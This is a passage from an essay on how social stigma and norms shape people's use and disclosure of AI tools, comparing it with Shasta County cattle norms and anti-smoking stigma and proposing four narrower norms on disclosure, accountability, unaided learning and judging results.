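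A reputation for refusing AI altogether might be more damaging, but Butler and colleagues did not test that. Employers can also pressure people to use AI even when their colleagues do not mind whether they do. Bansal (2026), in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, describes Dina, an Amazon developer who was expected to keep using an AI tool even though she had noticed that it often produced faulty code. She compared the job to "trying to AI my way out of a problem that AI caused".

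### Where the check is weakest

Stigma may be strongest where it is least useful, judging by two technology companies whose engineers rated each other's work. At Gai's company, most engineers did not use a helpful AI assistant, and reviewers penalised authors who used AI. At Microsoft, nearly everyone used AI, and there was no detectable penalty. Heavy use is not the same as overreliance, and two companies are too few to establish a pattern. But if other companies are similar, social disapproval will discourage beginners who might benefit from AI and have little effect on the people who depend on it most.

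The loss of stigma might matter less if colleagues now discussed AI openly and checked each other's work more closely. Microsoft's engineers were comfortable with disclosure, but they left no more comments on code with the AI label than on code without it. Some reviewers left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, until the researchers required at least one. The number of comments is only a rough measure of how carefully someone read the code, and reviewers who expect most code to involve AI may check all of it in the same way.

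Mistakes can have wide effects in companies that use AI heavily. After a series of outages at Amazon's online shop, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" among the causes, but the reference was gone by the time managers met to discuss it, according to a Financial Times report described by Fortune (2026). Amazon disputed this, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its systems had let a human error spread too far. But it also said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Someone needed to check whether the wiki was still correct, and colleagues' disapproval of AI would have been little protection against the error, since the company wanted its engineers to use such tools.

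## Which social norms could limit harmful reliance without driving it into hiding?

The Amazon engineer who followed an AI agent's outdated advice needed a colleague who objected to unchecked advice, whatever that colleague thought of AI. A norm against unchecked work would be narrower than a stigma on AI users, but it would still depend on people noticing breaches and caring what others thought of them. Legal scholars have studied for decades when people do.

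### How norms govern without law

In 1982 Robert Ellickson, an American law professor, interviewed landowners in Shasta County, California, about stray cattle. In parts of the county, the law made cattle owners pay for any damage their animals did on a neighbour's land. Elsewhere, they usually owed nothing if the land was unfenced. In *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), Ellickson found that this difference did not affect how neighbours settled disputes. Nearly all believed that owners should control their animals, and in most years nobody sued over trespassing livestock.

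A good neighbour overlooked occasional damage by a stray animal and phoned the owner, who apologised and fetched it. If the trespassing continued, people gossiped about the owner, and some went on to threaten or harm the animals. Gossip usually worked, because neighbours also dealt with each other over water, fence repairs and the volunteer fire brigade, and expected to do so for years. Gossip failed on a rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, who cared little about his reputation. Neighbours' complaints to the county's cattlemen's association failed too, because he did not care what other ranchers thought.

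Close-knit groups can enforce norms because their members can watch each other and punish breaches themselves, as Ellickson (1989) notes in *A Hypothesis of Wealth Maximizing Norms*. The ranchers' norm was against damage, not against keeping cattle, whereas a stigma on AI use applies even when nothing has gone wrong. A brand also often identified the owner of the cattle, but AI text carries no such mark. A small team whose members review each other's work every week has the best chance of enforcing norms as Shasta County's ranchers did. The strangers who sent worthless reports to curl were harder to punish informally, as Ellis was.

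Gossip hurts because people want others to respect them. *The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms* (McAdams, 1997) bases a theory of norms on this desire for esteem. Thinking less of someone can take no effort, so a group can enforce a norm without organising or paying anyone. For a norm to arise, most of the group must agree about what deserves respect, violators must run some risk of being caught, and people must know about both the agreement and the risk. Even a weak desire for esteem can then have strong effects, because people struggle to avoid looking deviant or compete to look heroic. McAdams warns that the resulting norm can leave the group worse off, and that privacy can weaken norms. An employee can use a chatbot privately on her own phone, but her colleagues will notice if she cannot explain her own figures in a meeting.

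A norm can also fail because it is too harsh for people to enforce. Dan Kahan, another American legal scholar, made this argument about law in *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000). If a law condemns something much more severely than police officers, prosecutors and jurors do, they avoid applying it, and their reluctance makes the behaviour seem more acceptable. They will apply a milder penalty, and as they do, opinion against the behaviour can gradually harden. Many students at Princeton would never report a classmate for misconduct, but a student like that might still tell a friend to redo a paragraph the friend had plainly copied from a chatbot.

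In *Shame and Modernity*, the criminologist John Braithwaite (1993) argues that shaming controls crime best when it is "reintegrative". People condemn the act while still respecting the person, then accept an apology and let the offender back in. He contrasts this with stigmatization, which treats the offender as a bad person and so makes the company of other outcasts more attractive. *Shame and pride management* gives the example of convicts sent to Australia, who in Braithwaite's account helped build a society with little crime because that society gave them work and a respected place.

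His theory compares whole societies, which differ in many ways besides how they shame people, and using a chatbot is not a crime. The theory does fit the shame that students described, which led them to hide their AI use more than to reduce it. In an office, applying it would mean telling a colleague that two figures in her report are wrong, asking her to check the rest, and then reading her next report without suspicion.

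### What disapproval did to smoking

Governments have tried to reduce smoking partly by making it seem abnormal, a strategy called denormalisation. In England, the share of adults who smoked fell from 24 per cent in 2007, when a ban on smoking in enclosed public places took effect, to 14 per cent in 2018, according to *Perceived non-smoking norms and motivation to stop smoking, quit attempts, and cessation*. In Scotland it fell from 28 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2016, according to *E‐cigarettes, vaping and performativity in the context of tobacco denormalisation*.

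Disapproval does not explain the whole decline in smoking, because governments also raised taxes, restricted where people could smoke, put graphic warnings on packets and ran media campaigns. *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* notes that smoking declined as these policies became more comprehensive, so we cannot tell from national figures how much of the decline came from changing norms.

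Surveys of individual smokers offer more direct evidence. Schoenaker, Brennan and colleagues (2018), in *Anti-smoking social norms are associated with increased cessation behaviours*, asked 1,348 Australian smokers whether their family and friends disapproved, whether they felt embarrassed about smoking and whether they lived with someone who had recently tried to quit. When they contacted the smokers again a week later, stronger norms against smoking were associated with more attempts to change. But already wanting to quit may make smokers more embarrassed, and a week is too short to show who stopped for good. The English study also found that people are more likely to try to quit if they know someone who has stopped, so good examples may help too.

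Smokers also hide the habit from people who could help them. Patients at HIV clinics in Uganda feared staff would "bark" at them if they admitted using tobacco, according to *Tobacco use and cessation in the context of ART adherence*. A health worker said some chewed something before appointments to disguise the smell. In *HIV healthcare providers’ perceptions on smoking behavior among PLHIV*, another Ugandan study, one provider said that whether patients opened up depended on how staff had treated them.

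Some patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis at a South African hospital wrongly thought that admitting to smoking would make the hospital less likely to take them in. Nurses found cigarette butts on the ground but could not tell who had left them, according to *Perspectives of Hospital Staff on Barriers to Smoking Cessation Interventions*. In *Multi-level barriers and facilitators to implementing tobacco screening and cessation counseling*, a manager at an American health centre said that patients often deny smoking when a medical assistant asks. Doctors who believe these denials have no reason to offer help with quitting. In Australia, people consulted for *Reducing Stigma in Lung Cancer Screening* worried that smokers might understate their smoking history when discussing whether they qualified for a scan.

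These interviews show why people hide smoking but not how many do. The same disapproval can both limit smoking and drive it into hiding. In *It's not all about price*, a study of young people in Ireland who rolled their own cigarettes, one woman did not smoke in front of her mother and said this gave her "a bit of control". Another kept her tobacco in secret compartments in her bag.

The people who still smoke bear more of the stigma. *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?* describes denormalising smoking as a public health success, but says it may have stigmatised those who tried to quit and failed. *Resistance to anti-smoking messages related to the higher smoking stigma* warns that groups who already face a strong stigma may reject anti-smoking messages altogether.

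Stigma should work better against smoking than against AI use. Any reduction in smoking is good for health, whereas someone who gives up a useful AI tool may do worse work. Smoke also smells, and a doctor can test saliva for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, but no comparable test can prove that someone used a chatbot. If smokers still manage to deceive their doctors, a general stigma on AI is likely to produce more hiding and less benefit than the stigma on smoking does.

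### Four norms that target something narrower

Four candidate norms would each discourage something more specific than using AI.

| Norm | Harm it targets | How others can see a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | Readers trust AI output without knowing that they should check it | Seldom, unless the writer leaves obvious traces |
| Answer for your work and be able to explain it | People pass on work they do not understand | By asking questions about the work |
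| Do certain tasks unaided while learning | Learners never acquire a skill | Through supervision or a later test without AI |
| Judge the result and ignore the tool | Careful users suffer the same penalty as careless ones | By comparing many judgments, since a single unfair one is easy to disguise |

### Disclosure and the reward for silence

Readers are more likely than writers to think AI use should be disclosed. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked each of 727 Americans to imagine either reading or writing one AI-assisted text, such as a cover letter, a tutorial or a story. Nothing in the scenario prohibited AI. Participants then answered yes or no when asked whether disclosure was necessary.

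The writers' odds of saying yes were 80 per cent lower than the readers'. If 80 out of 100 readers said yes (odds of 4 to 1), about 45 out of 100 comparable writers would (odds of about 0.8 to 1). In the researchers' statistical model, this gap applies when the writer gave the AI little guidance. It almost disappeared when the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI towards it, mainly because readers then saw much less need for disclosure.

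Participants also saw more need for disclosure when the writer had used AI text with few changes, or could not have produced a comparable text alone. The writer's effort made no detectable difference, even though observers often call AI users lazy. Neither did the purpose of the text, whether it was to assess the writer, teach or entertain.

A label that says only "AI used" leaves out who decided what the text would say, which mattered a great deal to these readers. Some writers who responded to *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, a survey from August 2026, also feared that a simple label would make others think they had done nothing. A label such as "I planned the argument and AI shortened it" would serve both readers and writers better, provided it was true.

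*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) reviews earlier research and lists social factors that may influence this choice. Writers may be more willing to disclose if readers could detect the AI anyway, if hiding it carries a formal penalty, if honesty earns trust and if other people disclose too. They may be less willing if they expect scorn. The list leaves out how these factors combine, but the earlier sketch of a worker's choice can show how a formal penalty and scorn might interact.

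The table uses the numbers from that sketch and adds a formal sanction for breaking a disclosure rule. Using AI is worth 10 units, and not using it is worth 0. Hiding its use takes 1 unit of effort and carries a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, which brings an extra 5-unit penalty for deceit.

| Social penalty for AI use | Formal sanction for hiding it | Value of open use | Value of hidden use | Best choice |
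|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | −2 | 5.6 | Hide it |
| 12 | 30 | −2 | −0.4 | Stop using AI |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 7.2 | Hide it |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 5.2 | Disclose it |

When the social penalty for disclosing AI use is 12, no sanction for hiding it can make disclosure the best choice, because the worker would rather give up AI than use it openly. A severe enough sanction would stop the use, including use that helped. When the social penalty is 4, a fairly small sanction is enough to make disclosure worthwhile. An organisation that wants disclosure therefore has to limit how harshly people treat workers who disclose, as well as sanction workers who hide their use.

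Academic publishers mostly require authors to disclose AI use but do little to protect those who do. Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, examined 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other bodies. Nine of the ten require authors to disclose AI use, and the tenth bans AI-generated text. Only the publisher Wiley says that using AI to develop a manuscript is not grounds for rejection, and this appears in its guidelines for authors but not in those for reviewers. None of the ten offers a specific way to complain about unfair treatment after disclosure.

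Authors have reason to worry about disclosing AI use. Li cites an experiment in which disclosing AI assistance lowered a manuscript's average quality rating and made raters disagree more, especially if AI had generated content. Li also cites a 2025 survey of 5,000 researchers, in which 17 per cent of mid-career respondents had used AI to write part of a paper without saying so. The low disclosure rate that He and Bu found fits this pattern, though it may have other causes.

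Li proposes four protections for authors who disclose AI use. Reviewers' instructions should say that disclosed AI use is no reason to reject a paper or lower its score. They should also explain how to interpret a disclosure, and require reviewers to state a specific concern about the work before penalizing it, however much AI the author used. Authors should be able to complain if they think a disclosure counted against them.

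These are sensible proposals, but a reviewer who dislikes AI can reject a paper and give another reason. Wiley's policy may protect authors better. Eight of the other organisations ask for the disclosure in the manuscript, but Wiley asks for it in the cover letter, which only editors see. Li objects that this keeps the information from the scholarly community. A journal could meet that objection by hiding the statement from reviewers and publishing it after accepting the paper, when it can no longer affect the decision. Reviewers would then lose a possible warning of invented references, so they or the editors would have to check the references in every paper.

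Writers can also try to soften the penalty by choosing how they explain their use of AI. In Atlassian's 2026 experiment, 56 per cent of readers credited a colleague with effort when the colleague said AI had helped support the team and client, compared with 45 per cent when the colleague said it had saved time. The first explanation sounds more generous, but readers can't tell from either one whether anyone checked the email. If people learn to make their AI use sound unselfish, readers will still know little about how carefully they used it.

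Atlassian recommends changing workplace culture. Among participants who said their teams celebrated AI, the judgment that AI users were lazy almost disappeared. These participants also rated AI users as more efficient than colleagues who did not mention AI. But Atlassian did not assign people to these teams at random, and people who like AI may be more likely to join such teams or to describe them that way.

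Celebrating AI use can also lead people to hide its failures. A lecturer in the *Ownership* survey would not tell colleagues who were "in love with AI" about an AI experiment that had failed. Even when people admit to using AI, hiding its failures deprives their colleagues of information that would help them avoid mistakes. A team would do better to welcome reports of failures, as Amazon's October memo claimed to do.

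Disclosure is most useful when it helps the reader decide what to check. An editor who learns that AI compiled the references can look them up, but she can't do anything useful with the knowledge that AI corrected the commas. If writers were expected to disclose only the uses that readers might need to check, they would have less to report and would face fewer pointless penalties. This norm would still depend on honesty, because a writer who hasn't checked the references has the strongest reason to hide that AI compiled them.

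### Answering for the work

Under a norm of accountability, a person who submits work must stand behind it and be able to explain it, whether she wrote it herself or got it from a chatbot or a colleague. Nobody has to find out how she produced it. All ten organisations in Li's sample hold authors fully responsible for everything they submit, and courts do the same with lawyers. But the hundreds of filings with invented cases show that formal responsibility alone does not make people check.

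People may not feel responsible for work they do not understand. One respondent to the *Ownership* survey said of some AI-written code, "I don't even feel responsible for it", and expected to be annoyed at having to fix it. Another, who had reviewed the AI's output, felt "in the loop" but said "I wasn't in charge". The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from keen AI users recruited online and through the researchers' own networks, so it cannot show how common these feelings are. But the responses suggest why having to explain the work is a stronger check than signing a statement of responsibility.

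A manager can expose a breach by asking questions, without any AI detection. Suppose an employee submits a report with 20 important claims, and her manager asks her to explain three chosen at random. If she copied much of the report and cannot explain eight of the claims, there is an 81 per cent chance that at least one of those eight is chosen. If she cannot explain only two, the chance is 28 per cent. Three questions would usually catch wholesale copying but miss an occasional lapse. The employee also has a reason to study the report before the meeting, which the norm should encourage.

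The best evidence for this norm is Tao and colleagues' experiment, which measured students' actual decisions. Having to write reasons led students to accept fewer of the AI's flawed suggestions, even though nobody questioned them afterward. Older experiments on making pilots accountable had mixed results, so the effect probably depends on what people have to explain and whether they know before deciding that they will have to explain it.

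The norm can fail. A confident speaker may explain a false claim convincingly, and a chatbot can help her rehearse. A nervous colleague, or one working in a second language, may struggle to explain a claim she understands. Some useful AI results are also hard for anyone to explain, and a worker who has to justify each one may reject good advice, as workers in Almog's study did when others could see their AI use. A doctor in that position should be able to cite evidence that the tool is accurate for patients like hers, without having to explain how it works.

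If managers occasionally question everyone about the content of their work, admitting to AI use brings no extra scrutiny. Questions will work like a stigma if only people suspected of using AI have to answer them. Exempting people with a good record, as Ghostty did with its maintainers, saves time, but senior people can also rely too much on AI.

### Working unaided while learning

Holding students accountable for a finished essay may not protect the skill the essay was meant to develop, because a student can read an AI's answer closely enough to explain it without learning to write one. A better norm for learners would be to do certain tasks unaided, such as solving the first five problems, drafting an outline or finding the bug in a short program, and to allow AI for the rest.

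In experiments by Bastani, Liu and their colleagues, people who practised with AI's help did worse once it was gone. This supports the aim of this norm but does not show that a norm would get learners to put the AI away. The students in Fu's study often broke similar rules they had set themselves, and an honour code had no clear effect in a trial by Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues that measured actual cheating.

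Teachers cannot see when a student breaks the norm at home, but the low-stakes quizzes that some of Fu's students wanted would show how doing so affected the student's skill, much as an exam without calculators does. A student who relied too much on a chatbot would find out while she still had time to correct the problem.

Students may be more willing to enforce rules that they helped to write. *Participatory, not Punitive*, the study of a design course mentioned earlier, asked students what the class's AI policy should be. Kahan's argument suggests this would help, because a class is unlikely to write a rule much harsher than its members will support. The discussion can also show students what their classmates really think, which would correct the false impressions that secrecy creates. But students might agree on lax rules, or publicly agree to strict ones that they privately intend to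 break.

In a fair test, some randomly chosen classes would write their rules with the teacher, while the others would receive equally strict rules from the teacher alone. Researchers would then compare how much the students used AI, how openly they discussed it and how well they did in an unaided exam. Without the exam, researchers could mistake a class that had become better at hiding its AI use for one that had become less dependent.

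The norm will do harm if it is too broad. A student who avoids AI altogether loses explanations that can help her learn, and a student with a disability may need software that other students don't. Teachers can reduce these problems by naming the restricted task and the reason, for example "write the first draft yourself, because the exam will ask you to". They should also say when the restriction ends, so that students don't conclude that AI is shameful in general.

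Professionals may need unaided practice too, if the fall in detection among Polish doctors reflects a real loss of skill. But it would be wrong for doctors to practise on patients without software that finds more growths. They could practise on recorded examinations instead, where a missed growth would harm nobody.

### Judging the work and ignoring the tool

The fourth norm is that readers should criticise mistakes without considering whether AI was involved. Wiley's guidelines likewise tell editors to assess research "regardless of the technologies used". The ranchers of Shasta County followed a similar norm when they complained about eaten hay but left each other free to keep cattle.

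This norm makes checking worthwhile, as in the earlier example of lawyers who were ridiculed only for invented cases. It also stays useful when AI improves, as it did at curl. Judging by Almog, Lippman and Martin's caption experiment, close attention to the result may improve work even without a penalty for using AI.

But people can judge the work fairly and still think less of its author, as Gai's engineers did. The norm therefore has to cover decisions about people, such as promotions, as well as reviews of their work. An employer could check for breaches by telling only a random half of the reviewers about the AI use and comparing the ratings. Consistently lower ratings from those who were told would reveal a penalty that can't be detected from a single rating.

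Giving lower ratings to employees who disclose AI use would not always be unfair. A manager may want to know whether an employee could write a good report without AI, and she cannot tell from the report alone. But she would learn more by asking the employee to explain the report, or by setting a short task without AI, than by marking down everyone who discloses.

Judging the result also leaves the reader to do the checking, as curl's maintainers found. A project like curl may have to ask for a working demonstration of the bug before reading a bug report, which shifts some of the work back to the sender. That rule would apply to every sender, so nobody would gain by hiding AI use.

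Sometimes readers cannot judge the result in time. A wrong dose may look plausible until it harms a patient. Colleagues then need to see evidence that the work was checked before it is used, such as a second person's calculation or, in a legal brief, a link to each court decision cited. They can ask for this evidence whether or not they suspect AI.

For personal messages such as wedding vows, judging the result is simply the wrong standard, because the recipient cares whose words they are.
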